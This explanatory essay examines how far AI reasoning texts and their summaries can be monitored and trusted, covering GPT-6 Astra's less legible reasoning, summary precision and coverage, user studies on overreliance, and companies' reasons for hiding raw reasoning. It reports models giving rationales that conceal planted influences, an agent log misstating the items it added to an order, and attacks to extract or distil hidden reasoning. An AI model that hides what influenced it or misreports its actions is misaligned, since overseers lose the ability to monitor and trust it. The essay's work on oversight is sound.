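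Looped models are attractive because they can use less computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports studies in which they matched standard models with 50% to 90% less. Kahn also covers the argument that began in early September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used the method in GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

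Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to the statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a much older model. Depth here means the number of calculations that must run in sequence before the next token appears. It matters more than looping itself, because a 32-layer network that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer one that runs once.

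That answers most of the worry about Astra's own design, but less of the worry about its successors. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. It is unclear whether companies would gain much from adding more loops. The largest looped model in the published research uses only two loops, although a smaller one has run with 64.

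### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and answers a question about what Astra did. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well this worked. The main cause was that Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote little or nothing. Most of the decrease disappeared when the reasoning was longer.

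The problem remained in one set of health questions, where a change the testers had planted shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. This is much the same failure as in the 2025 hint experiment, now in one of the most capable models available. On the same questions, though, Astra's final answers cited the planted change more often than Sol's did. Final answers can therefore become more transparent about what influenced them even as the reasoning becomes less transparent.

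Astra can also do much more than earlier models without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch the reasoning off completely.

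Recurrent depth may have little to do with these changes. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the text less trustworthy, but said it was "quite confident" that architectural changes were not responsible. That statement does not cover every reason for the decline. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the reasoning was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons: models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, they can do more without writing any, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other systems, which OpenAI has to supervise in training.

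The raw reasoning is still useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it generally did much better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers. But users would learn less from reading Astra's reasoning than they would have from reading Sol's, and for some requests there would be almost nothing to publish.

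## Is the summary faithful to the reasoning behind it?

Most people who use Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT can read at most a summary of the model's reasoning. That summary may contain errors in addition to whatever the raw reasoning left out, and summary fidelity covers only the errors the summariser introduces.

### Precision and coverage

Two quantities measure a summariser's additions and omissions separately:

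precision = claims in the summary that the raw reasoning supports ÷ all claims in the summary

coverage = material factors in the raw reasoning that the summary keeps ÷ all material factors in the raw reasoning

Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing a loan to a bakery, and the summary makes ten claims. An auditor finds support in the raw reasoning for all of them except the claim that the bakery's profits are below average for its trade, so precision is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. The raw reasoning contains four material factors: falling sales, a large debt due in March, a lease that is about to end, and a single customer who buys half the bread. The summary mentions only the sales and the debt, so coverage is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The other supported claims describe details that did not affect the answer, such as the bakery's age.

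Either score is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A summary consisting only of "Sales are falling" would have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. An empty summary makes no claims, so its precision is undefined (0 ÷ 0) and its coverage is zero. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a 2026 study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, used OpenAI models with three prompt settings. The API returned an empty summary in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although it had billed the researchers for thousands of reasoning tokens.

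Both scores depend on judgment. The auditor has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and a lenient judge will find support more often than a strict one, as in the hint experiments. Coverage is harder to measure, because the auditor would have to test each factor by experiment, as the bank's employee did with the address. Counting the reasons described as decisive in the raw reasoning takes less work, but those may not be the reasons that decided the case.

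The auditor also needs a rule for summaries that state a claim more confidently than the reasoning did. If the raw reasoning has "the lease probably ends in June" and the summary has "the lease ends in June", a lenient auditor would call the claim supported, but a strict one would not. The strict rule is better for a reader deciding whether to check the date with the landlord.

### How a true summary can mislead

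Suppose a shop owner asks a model how much tax the shop owes. In its raw reasoning, the model first guesses £4,200, then tries to check the guess. One method gives £5,100. The model cannot find a mistake, notes that it may have misread a rule, and abandons the method. It tries another, gets £4,200 and stops. The summary reads, "I applied the small business relief and calculated the tax as £4,200." The summary is true, and its precision is 100%.

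The model got two results and kept the one that matched its guess, but the owner would probably picture one straightforward calculation. The summary omits the doubt about the rule and the abandoned attempt, which an accountant would want to examine. It also does not show that the guess came first, so a check of a guessed answer looks like an independent derivation. The check is weaker evidence because the model stopped looking for errors once it reached the number it had started with.

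An accountant who can verify every step loses little if the summary leaves out that the model guessed the result beforehand, since a valid calculation is valid either way. The risk is greater for readers who cannot follow the steps and judge the answer by how smoothly the model seems to have reached it.

A summary can misrepresent how a model reached its answer even when it leaves nothing out. Li and colleagues found that models often keep writing after their internal state has settled on an answer. A summariser that reads only the text cannot detect this, so it may present the later steps as the ones that led to the answer. Anthropic's summaries can also appear while the model is still working, so the summariser may have to describe a step before the model abandons it.

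*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) examined summaries that language models wrote of unfinished conversations. It found that 62.5% presented an unresolved ambiguity as settled, while only 5.0% contained a wrong guess about what the user meant. An auditor who looked only for wrong guesses would therefore have missed most of the summaries that had lost a doubt. Summaries of reasoning may lose doubts more or less often than these summaries of conversations did.

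### The most a summary can reveal

Suppose a model's raw reasoning admits a decisive influence 25% of the time, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Suppose also that the summariser keeps 90% of these admissions. The 90% is an assumption made for the sake of the example, not a measurement. The reader's chance of learning about the influence is then:

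0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, or 22.5%

Out of 1,000 answers that a hint had changed, an acknowledgement of the hint's influence would appear in the raw reasoning for 250 and in the summary for 225. A perfect summariser would add only 25, because it can keep only the acknowledgements already in the reasoning. If the reasoning included them twice as often, the same imperfect summariser would raise the number in summaries from 225 to 450.

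The summariser matters more when the raw reasoning discloses more. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best model in Young's tests, acknowledged hints 89.9% of the time. If a summariser kept 90% of those acknowledgements, readers would learn of the hint in about 81% of cases. If it kept half, they would learn of it in about 45%, and the summariser would account for most of the loss. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative than its predecessor's, so even a perfect summary of it would reveal less.

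Even if the average is 90%, summaries could be least likely to mention the influences that readers would most object to. For example, a summariser that filters harmful content might keep nearly every mention of a professor's opinion but drop many mentions of unauthorised access.

Information theory gives a more general version of this limit. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) considers a prompt X, raw reasoning Z and an output O. Its central quantity is the conditional mutual information I(Z; O | X), which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. If a summariser produces a summary S from only the prompt and the raw reasoning, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives:

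I(S; O | X) ≤ I(Z; O | X)

The summary cannot contain more information about the output than the raw reasoning does. This limits what an ideal reader could extract, but the paper distinguishes ideal monitors from practical ones with limited capacity. A loan officer with five minutes to read 4,000 words has very limited capacity, and might learn more from a good summary than from the full text.

The 25% limit also holds only if the summariser reports a clue's use only when the model admits it. METR's detector could often identify that a model had used a clue even when the reasoning did not mention it. A summariser could make similar inferences and write, "The answer matches the professor's suggestion, which may have influenced it." Readers might find this very useful, but they would need to know that it was the summariser's suspicion and not something the model had written. If the summary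 did not make this clear, the inference would count against its precision.

### What companies have published

Anthropic tells developers that summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but gives no score to support this. The claim mattered less in 2025, when users saw most thought processes in full. Only about 5% were long enough for a smaller model to summarise, according to the Claude 4 system card (Anthropic's safety report on the model), which a commenter quotes in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Anthropic no longer shows the raw reasoning at all, so every reader now depends on the summary.

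With Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest because of how Anthropic displays the text. A reader could easily conclude that the model had reasoned most thoroughly at the start.

OpenAI has published test results for its summarisers, but the tests concern safety. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) reports that when o1-preview was given a set of harmful requests, 0.06% of the summaries contained forbidden content that was absent from the answer. OpenAI also checked whether the summaries improperly repeated training data and found no instances.

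We can learn almost nothing about fidelity from the 0.06% figure, because the test compared the summary with the answer and not with the raw reasoning. The test would pass a summary that invented a harmless reason and fail one that accurately copied a harmful sentence from the raw reasoning. OpenAI had also trained the summariser to avoid forbidden content, which may sometimes require it to leave out part of what the model wrote.

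Later tests were similar. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* gives the summariser a score of 0.95 for avoiding unsafe content. Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that investigates a question online, used a second model, o3-mini, to write the summaries under custom instructions. The *deep research system card* reports that OpenAI ran its standard content and safety tests on that model. A summariser could do well on all these tests while omitting half the material factors.

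### What outside researchers have found

Direct evidence on the accuracy of commercial summaries is scarce. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared 33 summaries from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the hidden reasoning behind them, all on competition mathematics. They found individual cases in which the summary presented a check as a derivation, stated a guess as a definite value or covered only the end of the reasoning. The sample is too small and too specialised to show how often such faults occur in commercial products.

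Open-weight models allow larger studies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models. It compared the raw reasoning with the final answer, not with a summary.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Raw reasoning and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

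The raw reasoning acknowledged the hint in 87.7% of cases and the answer did so in 32.3%, so the answer repeated about 37% of the acknowledgements (32.3 ÷ 87.7). If a summariser did equally badly, readers would miss nearly two-thirds of the acknowledgements in the reasoning. It might do much better, because a summary is meant to report the reasoning, while an answer only has to address the question.

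Researchers who study OpenAI's hosted models cannot check the reasoning summaries, and two studies handled them differently. The European Court of Human Rights study left them out of its scoring because a summary is at most a "possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) analysed 862 summaries written at a low effort setting and 899 at a high one. The high-effort summaries more often mentioned influential sources, publication dates and relevance, while the low-effort ones more often mentioned citation formatting.

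GPT-5.5 may choose its sources more carefully at high effort. The references it produced were easier to verify, which supports this explanation. But the summariser may also pick out different details when it has a different text to work from. Among the high-effort summaries, the longer ones generally mentioned more of the features the researchers were counting, so part of the difference could come from how much the summariser wrote. The researchers could not separate these effects without the raw reasoning.

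### Why outsiders cannot check

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay written when OpenAI's o3 was new, argues that "no tools currently exist" for assessing how faithful the summaries are. The larger obstacle is access. Two people could roughly estimate a summary's precision by hand if they had both the summary and the full reasoning, but customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google normally receive only the summary.

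Even a specialist evaluator may not get both the summary and the raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had no access to o1's raw reasoning when it examined the model in 2024. It instead prompted o1 for brief summaries of its reasoning, so it relied on the model's own account while investigating whether the model was deceptive.

Outsiders can still test the whole process by planting hints and counting how often the summary mentions them. Suppose it mentions 15% of the hints that changed an answer. The model may have admitted 15% of them in its reasoning and the summariser kept every admission, or the model may have admitted 60% and the summariser kept a quarter. The reader is equally badly informed either way, but a better summariser would help only in the second case, where it could raise the rate to 60%.

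Open-weight models only partly avoid the problem. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss can return the raw reasoning and a summary side by side, so a deployer can compare them. However, this tests the deployer's chosen summariser, which may not be the one OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

With sampled access, a company would show an independent auditor the raw reasoning and its summary for a random selection of requests. The auditor could then estimate precision and coverage, find out whether the model or the summariser caused an omission, and check whether the summariser did worse on particular subjects, such as medicine. The company would not have to publish any raw reasoning. The essay goes further and proposes giving full reasoning to businesses that use a model in critical applications, and more access to researchers and regulators.

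The auditor, not the company, would have to choose the sample. The auditor could send test prompts through an ordinary customer account and request the raw reasoning afterwards. This would make it hard for the company to use a better summariser for the test, and it would avoid exposing other customers' conversations. With Anthropic's models, the auditor would already hold an encrypted copy of the reasoning from the time of the request. If the company decrypted that copy under supervision, it would have difficulty substituting a tidier text. The results would apply only to the summariser tested, so the company would need a new sample whenever it changed the summariser. The sample would also have to be large enough to give the precision that a standard required.

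## Do people judge answers better when they can read the reasoning?

Even a faithful reasoning text with an accurate summary is of limited use if readers still accept wrong answers. Researchers can test this directly by showing people right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept.

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was correct, as Palod and colleagues recount. Explanations then were often highlighted features or scores. Reasoning models write pages of fluent argument, which could give readers more to check or persuade them more.

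### Ten problems from a law school test

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems each, in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI assistant at least once per problem and then choose their own answer. The researchers picked problems on which the assistant was right five times out of ten, so someone who copied every answer would have scored 5.

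One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw the raw reasoning before each answer, and another saw a reasoning summary with the answer.

| Average result | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

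People who read summaries trusted the assistant more than people who saw only answers, but they solved no more problems (6.18 versus 6.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance). People who read the full reasoning also trusted the assistant more, but solved fewer problems. All three groups scored above 5, so they rejected some of the assistant's mistakes. The study had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the assistant helped.

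People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems, but their estimates did not reliably track their scores in any group. They were about five to seven points more confident, on a 100-point scale, about the problems they got right than about those they got wrong, and reading the reasoning did not widen this gap. People who reported that they planned and monitored their own thinking when using AI overestimated their scores more than others did. A company that surveyed its users about how carefully they check answers could therefore get very misleading results.

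The poor score for full reasoning has several possible causes. GPT-5 does not reveal its raw reasoning, so that group used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b instead. Both models got five of the ten problems right, but their writing and the kinds of mistakes they made may have differed. The full-reasoning group also had to click a button to see the answer, while the summary group saw the reasoning and answer together. The researchers meant the button to make people think for themselves first, which should have raised their scores. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had the button.

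In the full-reasoning group, 35.3% of people said they used the assistant as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Only 20.8% of the full-reasoning group and 28.6% of the summary group said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the assistant's. Another 10.4% of the full-reasoning group found the text a burden, and one person asked the model to "dumb it down".

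### When readers cannot solve the problem themselves

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who would depend on the explanation, unlike someone who can solve a logic problem without it. They showed 125 high school graduates AI answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Each participant saw one of five displays. The raw reasoning came from DeepSeek R1.

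| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning persuades people without informing them, but in its own figures, raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

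Stronger evidence of persuasion is that people were much more willing to accept answers when they said the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached them. But feeling that they understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged more of the answers correctly.

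Raw reasoning may have done better here than in the LSAT experiment because these readers had little reasoning of their own for it to displace. The two experiments also used different models, so this is only a guess.

Other results are also mixed. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness, and the AI's explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Average accuracy can rise like this simply because the AI is right more often than the people are. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, arguments for an answer made implausible answers seem more plausible but made highly plausible correct answers seem less plausible.

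### Finding a mistake in the text

Finding a faulty step is a different skill from deciding whether to accept an answer. Lim and colleagues tested how well 50 people could find faulty steps in reasoning that GPT-5 had laid out in six ways. They chose problems for which all six versions reached the right answer, then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the versions.

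| Layout | People who preferred it | False alarms on sound texts | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

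The most popular layout was among the worst for locating errors, and plain steps were the best. Preferences did sometimes match performance. Plain steps tied for second in popularity, and people who thought the series of smaller problems was good for locating errors were largely right, although that layout also produced the most false alarms. Each person judged each layout only once, on either a sound or a faulty text, so the difference between the highest and lowest false-alarm rates may be only three or four judgments. The gap in errors located, between 95.5% and 57.1%, is stronger evidence of a real difference.

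Readers are much less likely to notice a missing step than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a moral judgment about a pictured situation, along with an AI explanation. Some explanations were sound. In others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the errors they reported in explanations with a missing step were probably lucky guesses.

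This is a problem for summaries, because a summary has to leave things out. A loan officer might notice that a summary contradicts itself about a business's cash flow, but would have no obvious reason to wonder about an address it never mentions. The researchers also found that missing steps were the most common fault in unaltered explanations by six models. The 39.4% may not apply to other subjects, because some of their readers may have considered a missing step too obvious to state, and moral questions have no agreed answer to check against.

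People also caught fewer errors when the explanation sounded more certain. They detected 40.5% of errors when it used phrases like "without doubt", compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. Their trust in the system hardly changed. A summariser that drops a "probably" may therefore make readers less alert to other mistakes.

### Do readers understand what the model did?

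In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affected later ones. To find which sentences had this effect, they first deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each with four earlier sentences to choose from, only one of which had affected the later sentence.

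People chose correctly 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither training in science or engineering nor taking longer made a significant difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

One example shows why the test is so hard. A model is working out how far a runner named James sprints each week, and it writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably trace this to the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started on something else. A reader who chose the sentence giving the length would still have followed the arithmetic. The test therefore shows that people cannot predict how a model's text will unfold, which matters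 if they treat the reasoning as a record of causes, but it does not show that they cannot check the arithmetic.

Scores also depended on which model produced the reasoning. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and 20.9%, worse than guessing, on Qwen3-32B's. A standard that relied on readers' ability to follow raw reasoning would require testing each model separately.

A better display can help people follow the reasoning. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned raw reasoning into interactive diagrams with short labels that opened to show the original wording. In a study with 18 people, readers understood the model's approach more accurately and with less effort from the diagrams than from plain text. This is good evidence about comprehension but not about reliance. *Graphionale* (2026) tested decisions in an experiment with 204 people, comparing reasoning drawn as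 a graph with ordinary text. The effect of the graphs on calibration varied with the type of task, according to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026).

### Why reasoning can mislead its readers

People often mistakenly think they understand a problem because the explanation is easy to read. In the LSAT experiment, both kinds of reasoning made the assistant more interesting and enjoyable to use, and enjoyment predicted how much people overestimated their performance better than trust did. Fernandes and colleagues take this as evidence that people treated a pleasant, fluent exchange as a sign that they had done well. But this is only a correlation, and people rated their enjoyment after finishing the problems, so thinking they had done well may have made them enjoy the task more. The paper also cites a 2019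 study in which explanations that contained no useful information still affected people's trust.

People may reasonably decide that checking an AI's answer isn't worth the effort. Lim and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the finding that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough. Fernandes and colleagues draw a different prediction from the same work, that long and demanding explanations should make people rely on AI less, and their results went against it. But those results fit Lim and colleagues' reading well, because a text can be demanding to read without making its conclusion any easier to check. Someone can check a line of arithmetic in seconds, whereas a loan officer who reads that cash flow is "weak" has to open the accounts to check this.

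Lower trust does not always lead to more checking, either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that linked each claim in an AI's answer about scientific papers to its evidence. People trusted the answers less but relied on them just as much. The paper suggests that checking still took more effort than people expected it to be worth.

Anchoring may add to the problem, because people who have seen an answer tend to start from it and adjust too little. Park and colleagues found that people who agreed with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error in its explanation. Agreement may have made them less critical, but finding an error would also have made them agree less, so the direction of cause is unclear. Hiding the answer behind a button is a weak remedy because raw reasoning usually reveals the answer before it ends. This may be one reason the button in the LSAT experiment did not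 help.

### What helps people judge answers?

Giving people sources they can check is among the best-supported ways to help them judge answers. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could see inconsistencies in what the AI wrote. This suggests that a company could help users more by leaving a contradiction visible than by having a summariser remove it.

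Sources help people judge an answer only if they check them. Earlier experiments cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or invented, and that their trust falls when they check the references and find them inaccurate. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less made more use of the evidence. Using the evidence may have led people to rely less on the AI, or people who already relied on it less may have been more likely to use the evidence.

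Marking uncertainty in an answer does not reliably help people judge it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking uncertainty in the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking. A single marking for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, which is useful only if they had been overconfident.

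In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers least often, 46.9% of the time, when they saw arguments on both sides. This is promising, but the drop from 54.2% is only about seven judgments in 100. The model also has to write objections to right answers. In one example, the objections to a correct calculus answer listed possible mistakes that the model hadn't made. A reader who knew no calculus could not have told these from real faults. Even so, the group that saw both sides accepted more right answers than the group that saw only the answer.

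Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that making people reason for themselves before they see a recommendation can reduce overreliance. Reasoning models often take a while to answer, and Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the interface could ask "What do you think?" while the user waits. They did not test this. However, Bo and colleagues found that several interventions reduced overreliance on language models without improving appropriate reliance, which can happen when people start rejecting good advice along with bad.

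*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) points out that aids like these are generally designed for people who can assess the evidence or form their own judgment. The best aid therefore depends on who is using it. A loan officer can judge an application before seeing the model's recommendation. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together usually can't judge that alone, and a link to the official leaflet would help them more than being asked to guess first.

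### Experts, developers and high-stakes work

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who spent about an hour on problems with little money at stake. A doctor or lawyer knows more about the subject, can order a test or look up a case, and may use the same system for months and learn where it fails. But a doctor may also have only two minutes per patient. We cannot tell from these experiments whether reading the reasoning would help doctors and lawyers more or less than it helped the participants.

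What people already know may affect whether reading the reasoning helps them judge answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they immediately knew the solution judged 79.2% of answers correctly with a summary and 80.0% with the answer alone, so the summary didn't help them. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged 51.8% correctly with a summary and 61.7% with the raw reasoning. These subgroups were small, and knowing how to solve one exam question is not the same as having years of practice.

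The LSAT experiment provides little evidence about whether developers benefit from reading the reasoning when they debug agents, because their task is different. They usually know that something went wrong and want to find out where, and they can test a suspicion by running the program again. Many of them say that raw reasoning helps. In a survey of nine experienced users for *When the Chain Breaks*, eight said they reviewed reasoning sometimes or often.

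*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, the participants worked at a large technology company and were familiar with agents. They could read a log of every step, with summaries and screenshots. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, according to the log, the agent had added three items to a pizza order. The participant believed this, but the shopping cart showed that the agent had added only two.

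People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the second study, people found the smallest share of errors with a flowchart, the display that most emphasized the process. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Faster checking benefits a business that pays staff to supervise agents, but greater confidence in wrong answers could cost it more than the saved time is worth.

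## Why do companies withhold the full reasoning, and are their reasons good?

Many developers say that raw reasoning helps them debug agents, and in several open-weight models it shows influences that are missing from the final answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still withhold it from their customers. Between them, they have given four main reasons: competitors could train on it, it may contain harmful or private material, few everyday users read it, and showing it would create pressure to make it look good.

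OpenAI gave most of these reasons when it announced o1 in September 2024. It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It also did not want users to see "an unaligned chain of thought", meaning one it had not trained to follow its content rules. The software developer Willison, who quotes the announcement in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, was "not at all happy" with the decision. Anthropic explains itself more briefly in its current guide, writing that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse".

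### Competitors could train on it

Raw reasoning is valuable for distillation because the model being trained sees the intermediate steps as well as the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, calls reasoning text a "prime target" for unauthorised copying. It warns that a copy can gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards.

There is good evidence that competitors try to copy reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But MiniMax accounted for more than 13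 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic says MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. Much of the copying may therefore have relied on Claude's answers and actions, which every customer has to see.

For the November 2026 report *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI tested how much more a copyist gains from the full reasoning than from a summary. Student models that learned coding and defensive security from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from high-level summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). But *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) showed that people can still copy reasoning ability when the reasoning is hidden, because answers and summaries reveal enough to train on. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably makes copying less effective, but it doesn't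 stop it.

Hiding the reasoning also helps only if it stays hidden. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had reason to fix this weakness, since *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a real extraction campaign that began in early July. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data copyists collect by around 90 to 99%. Secrecy therefore looks more effective than it did a few months earlier, when a determined copyist could often read reasoning that was hidden from customers who followed the rules.

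The defences also burden honest developers. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* says that developers with newer accounts who edit the earlier part of a conversation can no longer keep the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, such as shortening a long conversation. Developers who make them must now either change their programs or let the API drop the old reasoning, and dropping it can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

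Companies defend secrecy on commercial and safety grounds. Customers have little reason to care about the commercial argument, since competition usually gives them cheaper products. The safety argument deserves more weight. Anthropic says that foreign developers could supply unprotected copies to armies and intelligence services, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese security agencies have already adopted models from DeepSeek and others. If safety were the only concern, a company might show the reasoning for tax questions and hide it for hacking questions. The Frontier Model Forum would answer that copyists also target general problem-solving skill, which they can use for many kinds of attack. That is plausible, but OpenAI's test covered coding and security, so the test is weaker evidence for hiding the reasoning behind a tax calculation.

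### It may contain harmful or private material

OpenAI advises against showing end users the raw reasoning of its gpt-oss models because the text might contain harmful content or reveal instructions to the model that the developer did not want users to see.

Panfilov and colleagues' study of hidden reasoning supports the concern (summary reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*). In 315,320 blocks of reasoning from files that developers had put online, they found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords. They also found hazardous information in the reasoning behind some answers that had safely refused a malicious request, so a company that published all raw reasoning would sometimes release information its model had declined to provide.

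The privacy findings are harder to use as an argument for secrecy. The developers had published these files without knowing what the encrypted blocks contained, because private information in encrypted reasoning "isn't visible when you inspect a transcript", as Anthropic notes. If the text had been readable, a careful developer could have searched it for passwords before sharing the file. Several of Anthropic's newest models now accept a block of reasoning only from the account that created it or a linked account. This protects the information from strangers, but the account's owner still cannot read it.

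Companies that withhold reasoning because it may contain harmful content could instead remove the dangerous passages and show the rest. OpenAI already has some of the tools for this, since its summariser blocks harmful content. But raw reasoning is much longer than a summary, which gives a filter more chances to miss something. A company could reasonably withhold the whole text when the subject is dangerous, though this would be harder to defend for a bakery's loan application.

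### Few everyday users read it

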